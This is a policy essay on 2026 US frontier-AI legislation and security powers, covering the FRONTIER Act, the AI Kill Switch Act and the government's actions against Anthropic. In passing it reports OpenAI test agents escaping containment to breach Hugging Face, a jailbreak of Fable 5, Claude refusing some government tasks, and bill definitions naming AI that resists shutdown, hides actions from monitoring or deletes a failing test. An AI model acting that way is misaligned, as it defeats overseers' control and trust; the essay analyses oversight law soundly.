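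In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a test of their hacking abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An escape of that kind that injures nobody would count as a loss-of-control incident under the federal bill, but not under California's definition. After the attack, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, called for new language on containment, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

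Officials will often learn of an incident only if the company, or someone who works there, tells them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the June 2026 discussion draft protected whistleblowers. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complains that the July bill gives them no way to report violations. Members of the public, including employees, could confidentially report a critical safety incident, but a company's failure to follow its own framework does not by itself count as one. The sponsors' summary mentions no protection against dismissal for people who speak up, though California's law already provides it.

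Large and very large developers also need a yearly compliance audit. The auditor has access to the unredacted documents and checks whether the company has followed its own framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The audit can confirm that a company kept its promises, but a company that promised very little will pass easily.

The bill therefore requires very large developers to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess whether their framework, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. The organisation reports at least every six months. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can issue an emergency order.

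The developer chooses and pays the assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. The bill tries to counteract this by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke the assessor's licence if a model it has verified turns out to lack adequate safeguards. The assessor keeps the licence if it had already identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. A cautious assessor therefore has good reason to write down every weakness it finds. The threat of lawsuits would add little pressure, because victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed assessor only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and they would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence.

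An adverse report does not itself oblige the developer to fix anything. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or means to do, and the assessor then gives an opinion on whether that is adequate. The penalties for this part of the bill apply to a company that refuses access, fails to reply or misleads officials in its report to them, but not to one that replies honestly that it intends to do nothing. Bullock had asked for a clear penalty for ignoring an auditor's findings, and the July text still lacks one. Officials could act on the report, and bad publicity might push some companies to fix the problems, but the bill gives the Secretary no express power to stop the model unless a catastrophe is imminent.

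### When a risk is acceptable

Assessors must apply the bill's test of "acceptable" mitigation, which requires a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The test therefore does not give life strict priority.

A test that weighs a model's total benefits against its risks is looser than ordinary cost-benefit analysis of a safeguard. Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $100 billion and has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would cost $5 trillion. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the model passes. A $1 billion safeguard that halved the chance of disaster would reduce the expected loss by $25 billion, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour it. But the developer doesn't need the safeguard to pass, because the benefits already exceed the expected loss. The test therefore lets developers leave more danger in place when a model's expected benefits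 are larger.

If the bill gave life strict priority, the $100 billion would be irrelevant until the risk to life was gone or had fallen below some fixed limit. A weaker change would keep the weighing of benefits against risks and add a duty to adopt any safeguard worth more than it costs. British workplace law similarly requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Congress could adopt such a duty without claiming that no benefit can justify any risk of death.

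Sponsors of the bill could answer that assessors will recommend cheap and effective safeguards anyway, and that companies will seldom refuse them. That is plausible for a $50,000 fix, but less so for one that delays a release by four months when a rival is about to launch.

The definition does not specify how to value a death, whether a developer's profits count as benefits, or how to treat a small chance of human extinction. One assessor might treat extinction as the loss of eight billion lives, while another might add all the generations that would never be born. They could agree about every fact and still disagree on whether the model was acceptable. The Under Secretary could settle some of these questions by rule, but would then be making moral choices that the statute left open.

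### Compute as a stand-in for danger

Newsom's complaint about size applies to the federal bill too. The threshold covers a very large model that does only harmless work, such as writing advertising copy, but not a dangerous tool that took little compute to train. The definition of a foundation model also excludes specialised systems of any size, so the bill would probably not cover a drug-discovery tool of the kind Kolt worried about.

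The strongest argument for a compute threshold is that developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, when nobody can yet list the model's abilities. Compute records are also hard to fake. The threshold exempts small firms without requiring them to prove that they are harmless. It works reasonably well as a first filter, as long as someone then tests what the models above it can do and officials can move it when it no longer covers the right ones.

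The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Yet under the bill, the threshold should cover the models that present catastrophic risk, and officials should consider improvements in algorithms when setting it. Such improvements are usually a reason to lower the threshold. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A dangerous ability that took 3 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would take 10^26 in 2027 and about 3 × 10^25 in 2028. By then a developer could build the same dangerous model without being covered, and only Congress could lower the threshold to cover it.

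### Measuring what the law refers to

Khan, writing in June about OpenAI's blueprint, points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The FRONTIER Act relies on many of the same missing methods. Khan says a law focused on a few extreme risks should be simpler to administer than a broad one, but nobody knows how to measure some of those risks.

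The test of acceptable risk is hard to apply reliably because no assessor can currently estimate a real model's chance of causing disaster with much confidence. The 1% in the example above was invented. Two competent organisations could examine the same system and put the chance at 1% and 0.01%, which in the example would give expected losses of $50 billion and $500 million. The result of the test would therefore depend largely on which organisation the developer hired.

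Incident reporting has a similar problem, because the bill lists "loss of control" as a critical safety incident but doesn't define it. It is unclear whether a model that ignores a stop instruction for ten seconds would count. Khan notes that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, and that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Without a clear definition, companies might send officials hundreds of trivial reports, or hardly any.

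Another weakness, which Bullock raised about xAI, is that a company can satisfy California's law with a framework that contains little information. Khan finds the same problem in OpenAI's blueprint, under which a laboratory would write its own framework and decide what to redact. The federal framework duty similarly requires a company to describe its risk thresholds but lets it choose them. If nothing else constrained it, the company could set a threshold so high that none of its models would ever reach it.

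### Filling the gaps by rule

Defenders of the bill can reply that a statute doesn't need to contain technical standards if it gives officials the power to write them. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and would review them every year. A rule could, for example, forbid a company to choose a threshold that none of its models could plausibly reach. Such requirements would answer much of the complaint about thin documents. The bill also adopts some of the remedies Khan wanted for OpenAI's plan by requiring companies to report on each new model and file unredacted copies with the regulator.

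Licensing could help produce the missing methods. An organisation that wants a licence must propose its own benchmarks and explain how it will update them, and the Under Secretary may approve it only if every part of the plan is adequate. Several organisations could then try different methods, and officials could drop the ones that failed. Schuett and colleagues similarly suggest starting with broad principles and writing detailed rules as regulators learn.

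But someone in government has to be able to tell a good plan from a bad one, and that takes the same scarce expertise. Khan warns that whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as dangerous. If developers supply both the measurements and the experts, a neutral law can end up enforcing the industry's preferences. She proposes publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them and leaving the final wording to a public body. The bill helps a little by requiring the Under Secretary to make rules through the normal federal procedure, which includes public notice and a chance for anyone to comment.

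The supply of assessors is also a problem. Khan says hardly anyone outside the industry is qualified to audit frontier AI, and the FRONTIER Act requires licensed organisations to show that they are independent of that industry. Congress evidently expects some difficulty, because the bill requires a yearly report on how many licensed organisations exist and whether they can meet demand. Khan suggests the government could do the assessments itself. Private assessors make sense where there are too many companies for officials to examine, but she counts only about five frontier developers. Government assessors would not depend on fees from the companies they assess, and they could more easily use classified information about weapons. The government would still have to recruit them, and federal salaries are far below what AI companies pay.

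A very large developer's duty to hire an assessor takes effect up to a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first organisation with capacity to take a client. If officials used the full 180 days to write the licensing rules and approved an applicant the next day, the developer could still wait until about 18 months after enactment. If no applicant qualified for a licence, the duty would never take effect.

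## The case for national security as the ground of AI law

Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers might not have to hire an assessor until 18 months after enactment, but the US government already has powers that work within hours. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order against its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21pm on 12 June 2026 and announced their shutdown the same day. Supporters of a security-centred approach want to base AI law on such powers, which the executive already uses to control arms sales, sensitive exports and its own suppliers.

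Proponents begin with what an enemy could do with an advanced model. A hostile state could use Mythos's ability to find software flaws to attack a power grid. If that state stole the model's weights, it would spend far less than the developer, which may have paid hundreds of millions of dollars to train the model. It could then retrain the model to drop its safeguards.

National governments are better placed than anyone else to respond to threats to human life and national security. An intelligence agency may learn before the laboratory does that a foreign service is planning to steal a model's weights. Government weapons scientists can judge whether a model's advice on building a bomb would work, and they can keep the answer secret. A government can also forbid a sale, whereas a regulator that can only impose fines may act after the weights have gone abroad.

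Security arguments also win support from politicians who dislike most regulation, and export controls on chips are the best-established example. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, to limit the computing power available to Chinese developers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department often does this through private letters telling an exporter that it needs a licence to deal with a particular buyer. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind a broader Biden-era rule on AI exports, but the two administrations have disagreed more about the scope of such controls than about whether to have them.

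Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang give one of the fullest versions of the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They compare advanced AI to nuclear weapons and want the United States to deter rivals from racing to superintelligence, keep AI chips and model weights away from terrorists and rogue states, and build its own strength in AI. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, defends the government's powers over its AI suppliers. Bullock, whose argument from state capacity overlaps with theirs, wants Congress to create new powers for the purpose.

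### Where it parts from preventing mass death

Both approaches cover models that could design a pathogen, but a security-centred law mainly controls who can use a model, while a catastrophe-centred law controls how developers make and test it.

Suppose an American laboratory builds a system that might escape its control. The laboratory employs only citizens, keeps the weights in a vault and sells nothing abroad. Export controls would do nothing to reduce the risk, although the system would be just as dangerous as one built in Shanghai. Now suppose a model could help a foreign intelligence service read American diplomats' messages. The model might never kill anyone, but security officials would have an excellent reason to keep it from that service.

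The two approaches also treat information differently. California's frontier law relies on publication so that outsiders can compare a company's promises with its conduct. Security officials usually prefer secrecy, which is sensible because a published list of weaknesses also helps attackers. But secrecy prevents outsiders from telling whether the officials are right.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

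The June order was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and given a smaller group access to Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards lifted.

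The Commerce Department never published the order. According to Just Security, the most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department "inform" a company privately that it needs a licence. The department had regularly sent such letters about chips, but those usually concerned particular buyers, whereas this order covered every foreign national.

Bloomberg later saw a copy of the letter. Its report, published in News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), confirms that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited laws on civilian technology that could serve intelligence purposes, but did not explain why these two models needed restricting.

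The order's wording left Americans free to use both models. But American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", and the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. To obey it without shutting down the models, Anthropic would have had to know every user's nationality. Many people reach a model indirectly, through another firm's software. An engineer from India working in Texas, for example, might use a coding tool that sends some of her requests to Fable 5, and Anthropic would see only the tool's account. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from Americans, so it cut off both groups.

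An unnamed US official confirmed that the order existed, but the government's reasons for it are much less certain. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the concern, and that the company understood the issue to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's safeguards. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, wrote that the order reportedly followed a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, and that the White House worried about China gaining access to Mythos 5, but no public document establishes either point.

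Anthropic disputed the danger. It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, that the results it had reviewed were minor, and that other companies' public models could match them. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and none had found a method that defeated all of them. Anthropic accepted that someone probably would one day, but argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

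Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, and the government may have known things it could not reveal. Even so, the order was poorly suited to the reported danger. If the bypass made Fable 5 a useful weapon, an American criminal could have used it as easily as a foreign one, yet the order did not require Anthropic to block his access.

The department lifted the controls in two steps. Fortune (2026) reported on 27 June that Lutnick had cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" after what he called significant progress. On 30 June he withdrew the controls entirely. In the post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. In export control, diversion means goods reaching someone who is not supposed to have them. That phrase is about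 the closest the government came to a public explanation. The German broadcaster DW cited a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively.

The episode supports the claim that security powers let governments act quickly. It doesn't show that officials used them well, because nobody outside the government and Anthropic can compare the danger on 12 June with the danger on 30 June. The order worked if Anthropic made a real improvement between those dates, but if the company mostly promised to do what it was already doing, customers lost the models for 18 days and gained very little.

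### The Pentagon's supply chain designation

The government had already used security powers against Anthropic that year. In February, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, objected that the company would not let the military use its models freely enough. In June, officials had almost the opposite complaint, because they feared that the wrong people could use the models.

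The fullest public account is in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It believed that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about citizens.

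On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it did not, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

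Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The four-page memo giving the reasons was dated three days after the public announcement. The day after the designation, Emil Michael, the official who wrote the memo, emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a possible contract and said "we are very close here".

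Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, each with its own process for court challenges. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. DW reported that she thought the government could choose other suppliers but seemed to be punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She delayed the order for a week so the government could appeal.

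Lin issued a final ruling for Anthropic on 27 August. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could alter a model after deployment, and she found it undisputed that the company could not. She held that the designation was unlawful retaliation for speech, that the company should have had a hearing first, and that the statute, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, did not apply.

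The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other statute. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this statute refers to "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, and that the majority read it to cover a supplier's own safety training, whatever the motive.

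Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the military could reasonably worry that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". The majority pointed to tasks that Claude had refused for government users. One known case was at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. The record before Judge Lin indicated that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, as warning that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being named a national security threat.

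The two courts could both be right about the words of their statutes, but they disagree more directly about why the government acted. Lin found that it was retaliating against Anthropic, while the Washington majority found that Anthropic lost the work because it refused a contract term. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* notes that the designation upheld in Washington remains in force despite Anthropic's permanent injunction in California. Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case on 13 October, and on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed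 three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

### Power without a hearing

When officials can use a power quickly and without giving reasons, they can easily use it by mistake or out of spite. Seventeen former national security officials from administrations of both parties made this complaint to the Washington court in October. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their view that "conclusion first and justification later is the hallmark of pretext".

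The contract dispute explains why the Pentagon might want another supplier, but not why the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which had not been asked to run autonomous weapons, had to stop using Claude. The breadth of Trump's instruction is therefore better evidence of punishment than the Pentagon's refusal to buy.

Thayer replies in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. This is a good argument for choosing a different supplier, but a much weaker one for forbidding contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated work. Thayer accepts that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review.

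Defenders can also say that hearings take time. If a foreign service is about to copy a dangerous model, a month of legal argument could make the final decision worthless. The Washington majority accepted a version of this, noting that war with Iran began within days of the dispute. But urgency justifies acting before a hearing only if the hearing follows soon. Lin found that the government had shown no urgency, and it had planned to keep using Claude for up to six months.

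Courts may be too slow to provide that hearing. Anthropic's first injunction was due to take effect 24 days after it sued. That was quick for a federal case, but the June export order lasted only 18 days. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts decisions made under it from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies, so Anthropic could not have used some of the arguments that won in California. A statute could fix much of this by requiring written reasons, an expiry date and a hearing within days. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts.

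### Security as an argument against regulation

Politicians also invoke national security to oppose AI rules. They argue that if American developers have to wait for audits while Chinese ones do not, China may build the most powerful systems first, and American rules will then protect nobody. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation made this argument against the proposed ban on superintelligence.

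In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues against what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety oversight in the hope of gaining security through dominance in AI. He argues that this would not produce a lasting lead, because AI capabilities spread too fast. By his figures, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also denies that deregulation reliably speeds up innovation, since clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and investors. He thinks deregulation makes countries less secure, because it makes propaganda tools, help with bioweapons and eventually uncontrollable systems easier to obtain, and that all countries become more exposed if each drops its safeguards for fear of the others.

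Abiri's point about short leads is not decisive. A three-month lead could matter a great deal if a country used it to find flaws in a rival's military networks, or if AI systems were by then speeding up their own development. The strength of his claim about innovation depends heavily on which rule is proposed. Publishing a safety plan takes a large developer very little time, so the competition argument is weak against a duty to do so. The argument is much stronger against a pause of several years, unless China agrees to pause too.

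Defenders of the security-centred approach can answer that deregulation is bad security policy. A government that took theft and sabotage seriously would require laboratories to protect their model weights and would test models before relying on them. The idea of national security allows this policy, but it also allows the opposite one, and the executive usually decides which of them security requires. The Pentagon treated Anthropic's safeguards as a threat to security. The seventeen former officials thought the threat was punishing a company for its safeguards, because other developers would learn not to have any. In 2025 Britain and the United States dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes.

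A law grounded in national security could therefore become much stricter or much looser after an election without Congress changing a word. This flexibility is useful when threats change quickly, but it makes the law a poor guarantee of any particular safeguard.

### The state's security and its people's safety

A state can also become more secure in ways that put its own people in danger. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted hospitals across Britain by exploiting a flaw in Microsoft Windows. America's National Security Agency had discovered the flaw and kept it secret for its own spying until someone stole the agency's tools and published them. The secrecy helped American intelligence, but it also left every unpatched Windows computer open to the same attack, including those in American hospitals.

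Models like Mythos find so many software flaws that governments must choose more often between disclosing a flaw and keeping it secret. A safety regulator would normally want software companies to learn of each flaw and fix it. An intelligence agency has reasons to keep the most useful flaws secret, and a law that put national security first would tend to favour the agency.

Anthropic's two restrictions raise the same problem. Better surveillance might help the state catch spies, but it could also expose millions of innocent people to error and abuse. An autonomous weapon might win a battle and still kill the wrong people if the model controlling it is unreliable.

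One reply is that people are not safe in a state that cannot defend itself. Katsas worried about a system failing to engage partly because soldiers could die, and a missile that gets through kills civilians as well. Hegseth also argued on democratic grounds that the President and the American people should decide what their armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". He has a point, since it would be strange for a software company to have a veto over national defence, however good its intentions.

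But this argument is about who should decide, and an elected government can still decide badly. Congress could settle both of the uses in dispute with Anthropic by statute, which would give the limits the democratic authority that a company's terms of service lack. Until it does, "all lawful uses" includes any use that is legal only because earlier lawmakers did not foresee it. Voters can punish a government that abuses this freedom only if they find out, and security programmes are often classified.

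## How national security powers would fit into a statute

Congress could write an emergency power over AI into law and set its limits in the same statute, so that officials would no longer have to adapt laws on exports or military suppliers. Such a statute can treat national security as a purpose that triggers duties, a ground for stopping a model, a reason for withholding information, or a basis for exempting the state's own use of AI. The FRONTIER Act has some version of all four. A power to stop models gives the government more control over developers, while secrecy and exemptions make it harder for anyone else to check on the government and its suppliers.

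### Triggers and secrecy

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their most powerful AI systems. The Department of Homeland Security would revise the definitions of the covered companies and systems each year. It would have to consider, among other things, the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI capabilities in national security. Officials could therefore extend the requirement on security grounds without a vote in Congress.

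Other drafts name particular threats. Josh Hawley's Senate bill on AI testing defines foreign terrorist organisations and loss of control, and the FRONTIER Act lists weapons and cyberattacks among the ways a catastrophe could happen. Courts can check whether a model helps people build a weapon much more easily than they can review a claim about "national security" alone, because judges usually defer to the executive on what security requires.

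Security can also justify withholding information from the public. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can postpone its report on a new model for as long as it supplies the model only under confidentiality obligations that exist for security reasons. If a company built a model solely for an intelligence agency, the public might never see a report, although the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would get one.

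A developer also initially decides what to redact from its published reports on security grounds, and it has commercial reasons to hide a poor test result. As a partial check, if a state attorney general thinks a developer has redacted too much of an independent assessor's report, the Under Secretary can read the full version and decide.

### Exemptions for the state's own use

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act does not affect member states' powers over national security. It also exempts AI systems to the extent that they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because the exemption depends on purpose, it can cover a private contractor as well as a ministry. The word "exclusively" keeps the exemption fairly narrow. A company that sells the same image-recognition system to an army and a police force still has to comply with the Act, because the Act doesn't treat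 law enforcement as national security.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with many members outside the EU, adopted a convention on AI in 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence from the convention. A state also need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. This condition mostly restates existing obligations, so its practical effect depends on whether another court or treaty body can enforce them.

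The FRONTIER Act's exclusion of lawful federal activity, by contrast, removes a kind of risk but leaves the developer covered. A company that sold a model to the Pentagon would still have to publish a framework and report stolen weights. But risks from lawful military use would not count as catastrophic, so the Commerce Secretary could not use the emergency power to suspend the model because of them. For example, if the Army lawfully connected a model to a missile battery, the power would not apply even if the model was likely to mistake airliners for enemy aircraft. The answer is less clear if the model escaped the Army's control, since an escape is hard to call a lawful government activity.

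Governments have fair reasons for such exemptions. A civilian regulator may lack the clearances to inspect a weapon, and an enemy could use published test results to defeat it. But these are reasons to choose a different inspector rather than to forgo inspection. Congress could give the job to officials inside the defence department who report to the armed services committees.

### Three powers to stop a model

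Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the danger, then a final order after making a written finding.

Anthropic has drafted a rival bill and has been showing it to members of Congress, according to a Politico report of 16 October 2026 cited in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under Anthropic's bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would leave the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security.

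| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Anthropic's draft bill | AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from the developer's controls | A "covered incident" that has already occurred |
| Decision-maker | Secretary of Commerce | Judge of the federal district court in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
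| Time limit | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 days for a final one, renewable | Not reported | None |
| Review | Hearing within the department, then the district and appeals courts in Washington once there is a final order | A judge decides at the outset, appeal not reported | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours, appeals court in Washington within 60 days |
| Penalty | Up to $10 million per violation per day, and up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations | Not reported | Up to $20 million per day |

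Anthropic was subject to such an order in June and has an obvious interest in making them harder to obtain. Its draft also lists fewer dangers than the FRONTIER Act and does not mention chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA.

A covered incident under the AI Kill Switch Act can involve a system that interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down, hides its abilities or actions from monitoring, pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, or does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage. Homeland Security could not act until something had gone wrong, which is too late for a model that can design a pathogen. The definition could also cover a coding assistant that deletes a failing test when its user wanted the bug fixed,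 since that is arguably an unintended goal and the bill sets no minimum harm for pursuing one. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, which should rule out a shutdown in such a case.

The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the legislation. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes the attack as a warning rather than necessarily a case for the new power. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the breach involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. Homeland Security could argue that the testing exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill's definition of red-teaming (adversarial testing) requires a controlled environment,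 which the agents had left. The objection that the model was unreleased is harder to answer. Section 8 would avoid this problem because it covers development and internal use, but the Secretary would still need to foresee a disaster on the scale the bill requires.

A fourth proposal is too vague to compare with the others. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were drafting a bill that would let the government block model releases, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have and had published no text by 14 September.

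Lieu wants his bill passed before the current Congress ends. Even if the House bills lapse, their ideas have good prospects. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lieu will be the party's fourth-ranking member in the House.

### Section 8 and the June order

The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic's models is a useful test of section 8. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the jailbreak that Amazon researchers found let people use Fable 5 to find security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. Suppose the July text of the FRONTIER Act had been law and Fable 5 was above its compute threshold.

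The Secretary's most natural argument would have been that Fable 5 could give people help with a cyber weapon that was not publicly available. He would also have needed a risk large enough to meet the bill's definition of catastrophe. Damage on that scale is possible. The White House estimated that the NotPetya malware did over $10 billion of damage in 2017, although much of that was lost business, which the bill doesn't clearly count. But if the flaws were as minor as Anthropic said, the risk would have been far too small to meet the definition.

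Anthropic's other defence was that competitors' public models could find the same flaws. Two clauses in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives conflict on this argument. Under one, help that anyone can get from a rival's model looks "publicly available", so it should not count. The other excludes public information only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model, so a rival's chatbot would not qualify. A court would have to decide which clause takes precedence.

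The word "imminent" would have given Anthropic little protection. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can be present even if the harm is three years away, so on a literal reading almost every catastrophic risk is imminent. A court might read the definition more narrowly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court used the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" to narrow a broad statutory definition, and "imminent" ordinarily means about to happen.

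On the public facts, a final order would have been hard to justify. A provisional order would have been much easier, because it requires only a preliminary determination. The Secretary would have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless he explained in writing why the danger was too imminent for that. He could still have restricted access by nationality, since the bill allows orders about "categories of persons". But he would have had to describe the danger, which the real letter apparently did not do. He would also have had to state any correction that would remove the danger and the conditions for lifting the order.

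If Anthropic had received the provisional order on 12 June, it would have had until 22 June to request a hearing. The Secretary would then have had 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. He could have appointed the hearing officer himself, so his department would have been judging its own order. If Anthropic had requested a hearing on the first day, the decision might still not have come until 12 July, after the department actually withdrew its controls on 30 June. A separate request to rescind the order would have required an answer within 14 days. Without a final order, the restrictions would have lapsed by 27 July.

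At the hearing, the Secretary would have had to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means evidence that supports a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than "more likely than not". If he then issued a final order, Anthropic could have challenged it in the district court in Washington, but the burden of proof would then have been on the company to show that the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

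No court could have reviewed the provisional order before then. The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the act, is unconstitutional, but a claim that a particular order punished a company for its speech may not qualify. Anthropic beat the Pentagon in California partly on such a claim. If the Secretary let a provisional order expire and never issued a final one, the text appears to rule out any review of it. Courts dislike reading statutes to bar constitutional claims, so a judge might find a way round this. The Secretary could not repeat a provisional order without materially different facts, but he could still take a model away for up to 45 days without having to justify the order to a judge.

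### An official's order or a judge's

An official can act faster than a court, and sometimes a few hours matter because a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. An unnecessary suspension would deprive customers of some weeks of service and might deprive defenders of a useful tool, but a failure to stop an engineered pandemic could kill millions of people. For harm on that scale, officials should be able to act on evidence that would not win a trial.

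A company can lose most of its business during a long suspension, even if the government ordered it by mistake. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks the AI Kill Switch Act is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an intrusion. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also says that companies might do the minimum the government requires and stop competing on safety. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI supports the bill because no law now guarantees that developers can shut down a system that escapes human control. Congress could meet his concern by requiring a shutdown switch and letting a judge decide whether to use it.

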